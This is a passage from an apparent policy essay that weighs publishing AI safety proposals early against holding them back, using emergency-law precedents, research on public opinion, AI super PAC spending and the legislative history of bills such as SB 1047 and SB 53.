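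Ministers did not use Britain's general emergency law in 2020, which Moosavian and colleagues describe as a problem for the other side of this debate. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 was written with pandemics in mind, and a joint committee of Parliament had examined it in draft during a long consultation. Emergency regulations made under the Act lapse after 30 days, and they fall within a week unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Courts can also strike them down. A House of Lords committee thought the Act's own terms were a significant barrier, because ministers may not make emergency regulations when existing laws would do. Moosavian and colleagues suspect that ministers wanted to avoid the closer oversight.

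Both explanations may be partly true. Years of open discussion had given Britain an emergency law with better safeguards, but ministers still chose one with weaker safeguards. Advocates could likewise spend years building public support for a carefully limited emergency power over AI, only for officials to pass it over in a crisis if a less restricted power is available.

Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Moosavian and colleagues think these votes were too narrow to allow serious scrutiny, and the House of Lords had no vote. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* similarly criticises the regulations that ministers issued throughout the pandemic, which let them act quickly at the expense of scrutiny.

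### West Germany's drawer laws

West Germany's 1949 constitution gave the government few special powers for a war or an uprising. Many politicians remembered how emergency decrees had helped destroy German democracy in the early 1930s. The United States, Britain and France kept the right to protect their troops in an emergency until West Germany passed a suitable law.

Officials in the West German Interior Ministry drafted decrees that the government could issue in a crisis. Germans later called them *Schubladengesetze*, or "drawer laws". At first only a small circle in government knew about them, but by the mid-1960s journalists and trade unionists were discussing them in public. No crisis came, so the government never issued them. If it had, ministers would have been claiming powers that the constitution did not clearly give them.

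Meanwhile, people argued publicly about changing the constitution itself. In 1960 the interior minister, Gerhard Schröder, proposed an amendment that would have let the government rule largely by decree in an emergency. It needed a two-thirds majority, and the opposition Social Democrats refused to vote for it. Unions, students and professors campaigned against this proposal and its successors for years. In May 1968 tens of thousands of people marched on Bonn, the capital. Less than three weeks later a coalition of the two largest parties passed the emergency laws by 384 votes to 100.

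The years of dispute had changed the text, although the protesters still opposed it. Parliament, not the government, would normally decide by a two-thirds vote whether the country was under attack. If it could not meet, a small committee from both chambers would act in its place, so the government still could not legislate alone. The constitutional court would keep working, and the government could not use its emergency powers to break strikes over pay and working conditions.

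Some supporters of the amendment said that a public law with limits was safer than the secret drawer laws ministers already had. Opponents took those drafts as a sign of how little they could trust ministers with any emergency power.

Germany still has the 1968 laws but has never declared a state of defense. The most controversial powers are therefore as untested as the drawer laws were, though soldiers have helped after floods under another part of the package. The comparison can't show which text would have worked better in a war, but it does suggest that faults may remain in a secret draft that public criticism would have exposed. Critics had eight years to find faults in the public version, and politicians fixed several of them.

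### Reforms that voters did not expect

Some governments have surprised their voters without having an emergency plan prepared in private. New Zealand is the best-known example. The Labour Party won the July 1984 election there during a run on the currency. Its manifesto had been vague about economic policy. Within days the government devalued the New Zealand dollar by 20%. Over the next three years the finance minister, Roger Douglas, let the currency float, removed most farm subsidies, introduced a sales tax and began turning government departments into companies.

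Douglas had worked on these ideas with a small group of colleagues and officials. Economists would have recognized nearly all of the ideas, and in 1980 he had published a book with some of his proposals. But voters had not chosen this program in 1984, and many traditional Labour supporters would have opposed it.

Douglas later defended the method in *Unfinished Business* (1993), arguing that interest groups rarely agree to a good reform beforehand and that consensus develops once people see the results. He therefore recommended moving quickly and changing many things at once. A farmer who loses a subsidy will fight to get it back, but may put up with the loss if manufacturers are losing their protection too and tractors are getting cheaper. Speed also gives opponents less time to organize against any one change.

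The record partly supports him. Labour won again in 1987, and later governments of both main parties kept the sales tax and the floating currency. But Labour then split over how much further to go, Douglas lost his post, and the party lost the 1990 election heavily. The National Party took over and broke several promises of its own. In 1993 New Zealanders voted for a proportional electoral system, partly because they were tired of governments that could act this way, and the new system made the method much harder to repeat.

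In *Mandates and Democracy* (2001), the American political scientist Susan Stokes looked for the same behavior in 44 Latin American presidential elections between 1982 and 1995. In 12 of them, the winner campaigned on protecting jobs and wages, then introduced the kind of market reforms that voters thought they had rejected.

In Peru, the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa ran for president in 1990 on an open promise of drastic reform. Alberto Fujimori ran against it, won, and carried out a drastic reform within weeks. Peruvians already knew the idea well, but they were surprised that Fujimori adopted it. This is a problem for the argument for circulation, because months of publicity had helped defeat the candidate who was honest about the plan. Inflation then fell and Fujimori won again in 1995, as Douglas might have predicted, although Fujimori had shut down Congress in the meantime.

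Carlos Andrés Pérez had led Venezuelans to expect a return to the prosperity of the 1970s. When he announced price rises in 1989, riots broke out, and security forces killed hundreds of people. He survived two coup attempts in 1992 and was out of office the following year.

Voters in these countries could at least see whether prices had stopped rising. Consensus is less likely to follow an AI safety law, because voters can't see a catastrophe that the law prevented, while the companies it restricts will feel its effects immediately. People may come to accept the law after a frightening enough incident, but probably not because they can see it working.

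### Secret orders nobody has tested, and a treaty that was never secret

Since the 1950s, the US government has kept draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, that a president can sign at short notice in an extreme emergency. The current texts are classified, and no president is publicly known to have issued one. Records about older versions mention censorship and the detention of people whom the government considered dangerous. The government has kept such drafts secret for about seventy years, but nobody knows how Congress, the courts or the public would react if a president issued one.

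The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which Chatham House offers as a more encouraging precedent, was proposed publicly years before it was adopted. Micronesia and Mauritius formally proposed phasing down hydrofluorocarbons in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own proposal later that year and kept resubmitting it. By 2015 India, the European Union and a group of island states had put forward rival versions, which any government, company or campaign group could read.

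Governments used those seven years to bargain. India and China had objected that the gases did not damage the ozone layer and so did not belong in an ozone treaty, and poorer countries wanted to know who would pay. The final agreement gave most developing countries until 2024 to freeze their use of the gases, and India and several others until 2028. Kigali is a good example of persistence with a draft, but because the draft was public and no sudden disaster forced the deal, it is weak evidence for keeping drafts private.

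### What an outsider would lack

The people who wrote most of these plans already held office, so they did not have to persuade outsiders to read their drafts when the crisis came. Paulson could call congressional leaders to a meeting on the night of September 18, 2008, and they came. British ministers could introduce their own bill and rely on a large majority to pass it. Douglas ran the finance ministry.

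Most AI safety groups, by contrast, cannot introduce a bill, set a legislature's timetable or order a department to carry anything out. They need someone in office to trust them first, which is the difficulty Ezra Klein pointed out. Even the treasury secretary and the head of the central bank, with the president's support and markets in panic, lost their first vote in the House. A think tank unknown to the relevant committee would be unlikely to do better with a bill its members had not read.

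A government's private plan also raises different objections from an outsider's. Officials are supposed to prepare for emergencies, and a health department without a pandemic plan would be negligent. Officials also have staff to test whether a plan would work, although the Treasury's auctions show that this testing may not happen in time. An advocacy group has no such duty to cite when legislators ask why it kept its draft private.

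Chile is a rare example of outsiders succeeding with a hidden plan. In 1972 and 1973 a group of economists, many of them trained at the University of Chicago, secretly wrote a program of market reforms for contacts in the navy. Chileans later called it *El Ladrillo*, "the Brick", because it was so thick. The new regime had copies as soon as the armed forces overthrew the elected government in September 1973, but it did not adopt the most drastic parts until about 1975. Some of the policies outlasted the dictatorship. But the economists did not need legislative votes, because the generals had closed the legislature, so a group that hopes to work through Congress can learn very little from their success.

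The ideas behind the plans were also less secret than the texts. The US government had bought shares in banks during the 1930s, Sweden had rescued its banks in the early 1990s, and people on Wall Street kept urging the Treasury to buy bad mortgage assets. Most of the prepared clauses in the British bill relaxed rules that officials and doctors already knew well. The Chilean economists were applying doctrines they had learned in public lectures. Specialists could therefore judge most of these plans quickly once they saw them.

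None of these cases involved a really new idea that had been kept even from specialists. A drafter could use them to defend holding back the text of a familiar measure, such as a power to suspend the sale of a dangerous product. They offer much less support for presenting officials in a crisis with an international inspection system for AI when they have never thought about how one would work.

An outside group could avoid part of the problem by giving its draft to officials to keep. The plan would then have some of the advantages of the Treasury's memo, including authors whose names a minister or committee chair would recognize. But the group would lose control of the draft. Officials might forget they had it, rewrite it, as the British government rewrote its influenza bill, or use the powers in it for something else, as the Treasury did within ten days.

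## Whether early publicity wins support or organizes opposition

Early publicity could both help and hurt the same bill. Voters may find the bill less strange after hearing about it many times, but lobbyists can start organizing against it as soon as they read it.

### Whether people come to like what they keep hearing about

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers, some once and others up to 25 times. People gave better ratings to the ones they had seen most often. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect because the participants' only reason to prefer those items was having seen them before. More than a hundred later experiments have tested the effect. Liking usually rises with repetition, but it tends to level off and then fall if repetition goes on too long.

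*Headlines win elections* describes experiments in which people browsed invented news pages and then voted in a mock election. They tended to choose politicians whose names had come up more often, unless the news about those politicians was clearly bad. This effect appeared even after 40 presentations, although about 10 are usually enough to produce it and some kinds of stimulus lose their appeal after 30.

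Whether repeated exposure makes people like something more depends on what they thought of it to begin with. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell the same odors in several sessions. People came to like the neutral and mildly pleasant smells more, while the unpleasant ones became familiar but no better liked.

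The same limit probably applies to bills, though they are very different from smells. Most voters have no strong feelings about a licensing rule for AI developers, so hearing about it often might make them like it a little more. A company that would have to pay for the licence is unlikely to come to like the rule by reading about it every month. Unlike an invented politician, a real proposal that stays in the news for years will also attract critics, who will repeat their objections.

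Fang and Innocenti, in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, came closer to testing a policy campaign. They surveyed 2,688 Americans about a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return to everyone in equal shares. Some participants watched a video that explained the policy, one that corrected mistaken beliefs about how other people saw climate action, or both. Support rose at first, but the gain had faded several months later. But among people who saw both videos, the share strongly opposed was still more than 20% below its starting level (for example, under 24% if it had started at 30%).

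Softening up may often work like this, reducing opposition to a proposal without increasing support. That would still help a legislator who is willing to vote for a bill but fears angry constituents. Because the participants heard explanations rather than just a repeated slogan, the result is stronger evidence for publishing the reasons for a proposal than for publicity in general.

### What the Overton window explains

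Advocates who want to make an idea acceptable often say they are trying to shift the Overton window. Wikipedia's *Overton window* defines this as the range of policies that the mainstream population finds politically acceptable at a given time, and traces it to the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. It differs from a policy window, which might open after an AI disaster while a treaty on inspecting data centers was still outside the Overton window.

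Overton thought an idea's chances depended mainly on whether it fell inside this range, not on what individual politicians preferred. Conceptually's *Overton window* quotes Joseph Lehman as saying that officials can't pick any policy they like, as if ordering dessert in a restaurant, but have to choose among those that are acceptable at the time.

The Overton window is hard to dispute as a description, but it doesn't explain how an idea gets into the acceptable range. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* separates two accounts that people often confuse. Overton's own advice was to persuade people that your idea is good, because you want a government to adopt it. In the later version, which the article calls a mutant, you demand something outrageous so that a smaller request looks reasonable. Cinemas do this with soda, offering an absurdly big large so that the medium looks sensible.

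There is some evidence that publicizing an extreme policy can raise support for a more moderate one. In survey experiments, people who saw an extreme policy alongside the usual options thought the mainstream policy on the same side was more centrist, and their support for it rose. Their sense of where the middle was shifted, but their own views on the issue did not noticeably change. This effect might help a moderate bill but would do nothing for the extreme one.

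Publishing a proposal for an AI pause in order to make incident reporting look mild is therefore a different plan from publishing it to get a pause. An advocate who wants the pause has to persuade people to support it, as Overton recommended.

### Whether a radical group helps a moderate one

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might damage the whole movement's reputation. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total.

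The first experiment was about animal rights and the second about climate change. In each, participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's goals and behavior. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

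| First group's aims and tactics | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, violent tactics | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, violent tactics | 72.8 |

Violent tactics by one group raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2. In both experiments the effect was about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a participant from the 50th percentile of support to a little above the 55th. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

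Radical *aims* had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted people to stop eating animals altogether. The moderate group scored about 5 on the same scale.

A think tank that publishes a plan for a worldwide AI pause has radical aims and very peaceful tactics. These results suggest that it would lose support but neither help nor harm a group proposing a modest bill on incident reporting. However, participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more likely to contrast the groups than to judge one by its association with the other. The participants were also ordinary Americans rather than congressional staff.

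Other experiments are less encouraging for radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump, in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave fake newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but its only effect in the American one was to lower support for the radicals.

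Real movements give some idea of how long the effect lasts. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed what people wrote about the more moderate Fridays for Future. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation increased over a 30-day period, articles became friendlier to Fridays for Future, as did comments at left-leaning outlets, but comments at right-leaning outlets became more hostile. Over longer periods, the benefit disappeared.

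If AI politics works similarly, a radical proposal published in 2027 would do little for a moderate bill in 2030, but it might help one that was before Congress the month it was published. By condemning the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center bill, moderate Democrats may well have made their own AI bills look safer, but they did nothing to make a pause more acceptable.

### What a party label does

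Experiments on party cues, or signals about which party supports a policy, are better evidence for holding back. In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without a party label, liberal students preferred the generous policy and conservative students the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they mostly followed their own party, even when this meant that liberals backed harsh cuts. They also denied that the label had influenced them much.

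Just seeing that a subject divides the parties can have a similar effect. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), researchers showed each participant one of three charts. One gave American adults' overall support for nine gun policies, another also broke that support down by party, and a control chart was about the sale of baked goods. The researchers exaggerated the party split, showing 25% of Republicans in favor of an assault weapons ban when the real figure was about 37%. Participants' opinions moved toward those of whichever group their chart showed, which can push Democrats and Republicans further apart. Reporting that an AI bill has become partisan may therefore make it slightly more partisan.

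Party labels influence people less when they know what a policy contains. The political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that people who received a reasonably full description of a policy responded to its content at least as much as to the parties' positions. This is a reason to publish early, if advocates can explain a bill before a politician ties it to a party. Voters who first hear of an AI bill from someone attacking it will have little other information to judge it by.

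### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. It also covered discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and much else. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, calling it dangerous and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

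Few Republicans had objected to safety testing before a Democratic president required it, and some of their hostility to the order seems to have been a reaction to who signed it. But advocates had not spent years publicizing its text. The administration wrote it in months, after negotiating voluntary promises with AI companies that summer, and Congress never voted on it. The order is much better evidence about adoption by one party than about early publicity. A proposal kept private until a president signed it alone in a crisis could also be associated with the president's party immediately.

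A partisan label may also fade. Green-Lowe, whose group lobbied both parties, found that Republican staff in 2025 were waiting to learn the new administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. That summer, nearly every Republican senator voted to strike the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Green-Lowe had advised advocates to insist on cosponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed, which requires showing the bill to both parties beforehand.

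### Whether publicity created Leading the Future

Companies have more to spend against a proposal than voters do. The largest AI industry group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says industry-backed super PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

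Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. According to Transformer, the network had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed a total of $140 million. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

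Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a combined total of $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. By either count, the race accounted for about two-fifths of the two networks' spending on congressional primaries.

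Bores's loss looks like a strong argument for keeping quiet. He had warned in an article on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) page that the result would send a signal to every other politician. A state legislator considering a similar bill could reasonably have decided in July that the bill was not worth the risk.

But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a friendly candidate by defeating Bores. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, though he had an obvious reason to look for something good in his defeat. Still, the argument for holding back depends on opponents gaining more from publicity than supporters do, and here the supporters raised nearly twice as much money. They might not do so for a candidate with a less famous bill.

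The bills that Bores and others published are also unlikely to be the only reason the industry organized. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a group of super PACs that cryptocurrency companies had built to reward friendly politicians and punish hostile ones. Crypto companies didn't need to see an outside group's model bill to know they had billions of dollars at stake in decisions by regulators and Congress. AI companies have even more at stake, and state legislatures were already considering hundreds of AI bills, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk. Leading the Future started about a month after the Senate rejected the industry's proposed moratorium on state laws, and that defeat may have been the more immediate cause.

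Publishing a bill probably affected whom the industry attacked more than whether it organized. The network would very likely have existed without the RAISE Act, but it would have had much less reason to spend $8 million against one Assembly member. The same goes for the companies and investors that fought SB 1047 in California two years earlier. An advocate who holds back a proposal may therefore protect its sponsors for a while, but will not prevent the opposition.

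That opponent did less well in November 2026. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, Stan reports. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost, so the results may owe as much to party as to AI.

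The crypto industry had similar results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost. White argues that such groups get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the losses have weakened that fear. Sponsoring an AI bill may therefore look less risky at the end of 2026 than it did after Bores lost in June. It is still risky because Leading the Future had just over $20 million left and its donors could easily give more.

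### Stockholm's congestion charge

Support sometimes comes after a government acts, though both camps assume it must come first. From January to July 2006, Stockholm tested a charge on cars entering and leaving the central city. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (roughly $1.30 to $2.70) each time they crossed the boundary on a weekday. The city held a referendum in September, and the charge became permanent in August 2007.

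Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who helped design and evaluate the system, has described how opinion changed. The wording varied between polls, so the figures before and after the referendum are approximate.

| Time | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Late 2005, just before the trial | About a third |
| Spring 2006, during the trial | About half |
| September 2006, in the city's referendum | 53% |
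| 2011, four years after the charge became permanent | About 70% |

This rise apparently came from living with the charge for seven months. Familiarity with the idea can't explain it, because Swedish politicians and economists had argued about road tolls in Stockholm for decades, and a plan for a toll ring had collapsed in the 1990s, yet most residents were still against the charge before the trial. During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and people could see that the queues were shorter. When it ended, most of the traffic came back.

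Edinburgh asked its residents to vote on a congestion charge in February 2005, before they had tried one, and 74% voted against it. The two cities and their plans differed, but the contrast suggests that a government should run a trial before holding a vote if people will like the measure once they have it. Roger Douglas made a similar argument about economic reform in New Zealand.

AI safety rules lack most of what made the Stockholm trial persuasive. Drivers who crossed the boundary every morning could compare the time they saved with the money they spent, but voters can't make that comparison for a disaster that never happened. Stockholm could also switch off the cameras and go back to the old arrangement, whereas a country that paused AI development for a year might lose its researchers to other countries.

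A trial period could work against an AI law. If legislators passed an emergency rule for twelve months and no accident happened, opponents would say the danger had been imaginary, supporters would say the rule had worked, and legislators would need other evidence to tell who was right. Rules that produce visible information are closer to the Stockholm case. If inspectors had to publish the faults they found in AI systems before release, voters could read about the dangers the rule had caught, and companies might find the inspections less burdensome than they had feared.

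### Where the public already agrees

Public opinion is less of an obstacle to AI rules than it was to Stockholm's charge. In the 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans favored AI safety rules, and they must have included many people in both parties. The NBC News poll comparing AI with the immigration agency ICE suggests that attitudes toward the industry were, if anything, more hostile in 2026. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is stronger evidence than a poll because the votes had consequences.

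These results do not show that voters want every AI safety proposal. People may vote against a data center because of electricity bills or noise, or dislike AI because they are worried about jobs. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Advocates still have a good deal to explain to voters about an international pause, but probably not about safety testing or incident reporting.

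The industry's campaign spending supports the same conclusion. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realized how unpopular the technology was. Their advertisements often didn't mention AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

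For a bill on safety testing, then, the people still to persuade are mostly legislators, their staff and organized interests. A member of Congress may know that most voters want AI rules but expect few to choose a candidate over the issue, while a super PAC certainly will. Another year of telling the public that AI needs rules would not change that calculation much. A cosponsor from the other party might change it, as might a union, hospital association or insurer willing to defend the bill in public, but they would all need to read the bill before agreeing to support it.

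## How AI safety proposals have travelled from publication to law

Since 2023, governments have adopted some AI safety proposals within about two years of publication, far faster than Congress adopted Medicare. Other proposals have been public for longer and are still not law. The table follows five proposals up to early December 2026. Almost every idea has earlier versions, so the second column gives an early one that was detailed enough for an official to use.

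| Proposal | Early detailed statement | First bill or order | Adoption | Months from statement to adoption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | March 2023, a paper on checking large training runs | October 2023, President Biden's order | October 2023 (order), August 2024 (EU), September 2025 (California) | 7, 17 and 30 | Law in the EU and California; the order is gone |
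| Government AI safety institutes | August 2021, a paper on government monitoring of AI | November 2023, British and American announcements | November 2023 | 27 | Both exist, but the American one has no statute behind it |
| Published safety frameworks with incident reporting | September 2023, company policies | February 2024, California's SB 1047 | September 2025, California's SB 53 | 24 | Law in California; laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027 |
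| Approval before release | September 2023, a Senate outline | December 2024, Senate bill S. 5616 | None | Not adopted after 39 | Only proposed, though the White House does something similar informally |
| Ban on superintelligence | March 2023, a magazine essay | September 2026, the Sanders–Casar bill | None | Not adopted after 45 | Only proposed |

Each of the three adopted proposals either required companies to count, report and publish, or required nothing of them. The other two would let a government keep a product off the market or ban it, and they have already been public for longer than any of the first three took to be adopted. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but as with national health insurance, how much a proposal required seems to have mattered more than how familiar it was.

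### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold limits a rule to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The general idea dates back at least to the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, published a detailed design for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. That July a group of researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies suggested 10^26 operations as a possible cutoff for regulation, and President Biden's executive order on AI used that number in October.

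Probably very few people outside the AI policy community had heard of the idea by then. No known model had reached the threshold when the order came out, so no company had to change anything immediately. Officials also needed a quick way to separate a handful of large developers from thousands of small ones. The threshold was more like a clause than a whole policy, and officials can adopt a clause quickly when it is part of a policy they already want.

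The threshold for companies' reports, 10^26 operations, lapsed when President Trump revoked the order, but legislators kept using the number. It appears in SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that is still a proposal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how that bill would work. Any developer that trains a model past the threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. The top tier, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

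The history of those tiers is evidence for publishing drafts. An earlier version, the Great American AI Act, set its thresholds by revenue alone. The post's author had complained publicly that this would let a well-funded laboratory with no sales train the most advanced models without any obligations to the government. The successor bill fixed this seven weeks after the draft came out. The sponsors may have noticed the problem themselves, but such a mistake is easy to miss when only a dozen allies have read the text.

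### Government AI safety institutes

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in August 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023. That November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

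Neither government needed a new law. Ministers could find the money and hire the staff, so only a few dozen officials and advisers had to accept the idea. The companies also had reasons to like it, since a government laboratory that tests models by agreement does not threaten their release dates.

The institutes also lasted. The American one survived the change of president in 2025, though it was renamed from AISI to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). Officials had created it in months, but years later, at the end of 2026, Congress had still not put it into statute. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the act's June 2026 draft would do so with text borrowed from a longstanding bipartisan bill. Legislators were also already writing bills that would give CAISI far more power.

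### What SB 1047 lost and kept

Companies wrote the first published safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic released a policy listing the dangerous abilities it would test its models for and the precautions it would take for each, and the evaluation group now called METR explained how other developers could write one. The same month California state senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a safety bill. He introduced the full text, SB 1047, in February 2024.

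Opponents included Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener made concessions over the summer, such as dropping a proposed state agency, and the legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

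Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. In their June 2025 report, they favored transparency, incident reporting and outside checks. Wiener revised SB 53, a narrower bill, to draw on the report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
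| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Duty to take reasonable care against disasters | Yes, with lawsuits by the attorney general | Dropped |
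| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

On one reading, SB 1047 made the 2025 bill easier to pass. Legislators, companies and journalists spent most of 2024 arguing over what a safety plan should contain and who should have to write one. By 2025 they knew the subject, the large developers had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such plans, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The veto also led directly to the expert report, which Newsom would have had little reason to commission without SB 1047. The idea then spread quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, citing the laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

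The other reading is that the bill helped its opponents and weakened the result. It lost its strongest provisions, leaving mostly things companies already did or could do cheaply, and SB 53 then became a model that opponents elsewhere could point to. New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence for this. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the version that passed the legislature in June 2025, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. It would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the largest fine for a first violation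 from $10 million to $1 million.

New York kept the 72-hour deadline that California had given up. Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that it was the first state law to do so. The FRONTIER Act also includes audits, and the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December 2026. SB 1047's tougher clauses came back within two years of its defeat, so the defeat did not permanently discredit them.

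The first reading therefore fits published frameworks better, and the second is partly true of the audits and the duty of care, which lost time. It is hard to say how much of that delay the fight itself caused. Newsom rejected the stronger text, so keeping it quiet for longer would not by itself have made it law. The more realistic alternative was to start with something like SB 53 in 2024, which might have passed a year sooner. But SB 53 may have looked moderate in 2025 because people remembered SB 1047.

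A law also needs further work after a governor signs it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose co-authors include one of the leaders of Newsom's expert group, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

### Approval before release

A licensing rule would bar a company from releasing an advanced model until a regulator approved it. Lawyers had discussed an approval process for algorithms, similar to the one for new medicines, since at least 2016. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline of a licensing law.

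*Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*, a news report from that month, describes their plan to make developers register with an independent oversight agency. The proposal had a well-known sponsor from each party, but Congress was not ready for it. Blumenthal planned more hearings to help colleagues understand the technology so that Congress could move faster.

Senators introduced versions of the proposal in two later bills, neither of which Congress passed. In December 2024 other senators introduced S. 5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would bar companies from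 deploying a model, even as open source, unless they complied, and would set a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, but it is still only a proposal. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system in which no company could release an advanced model without approval, and says this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

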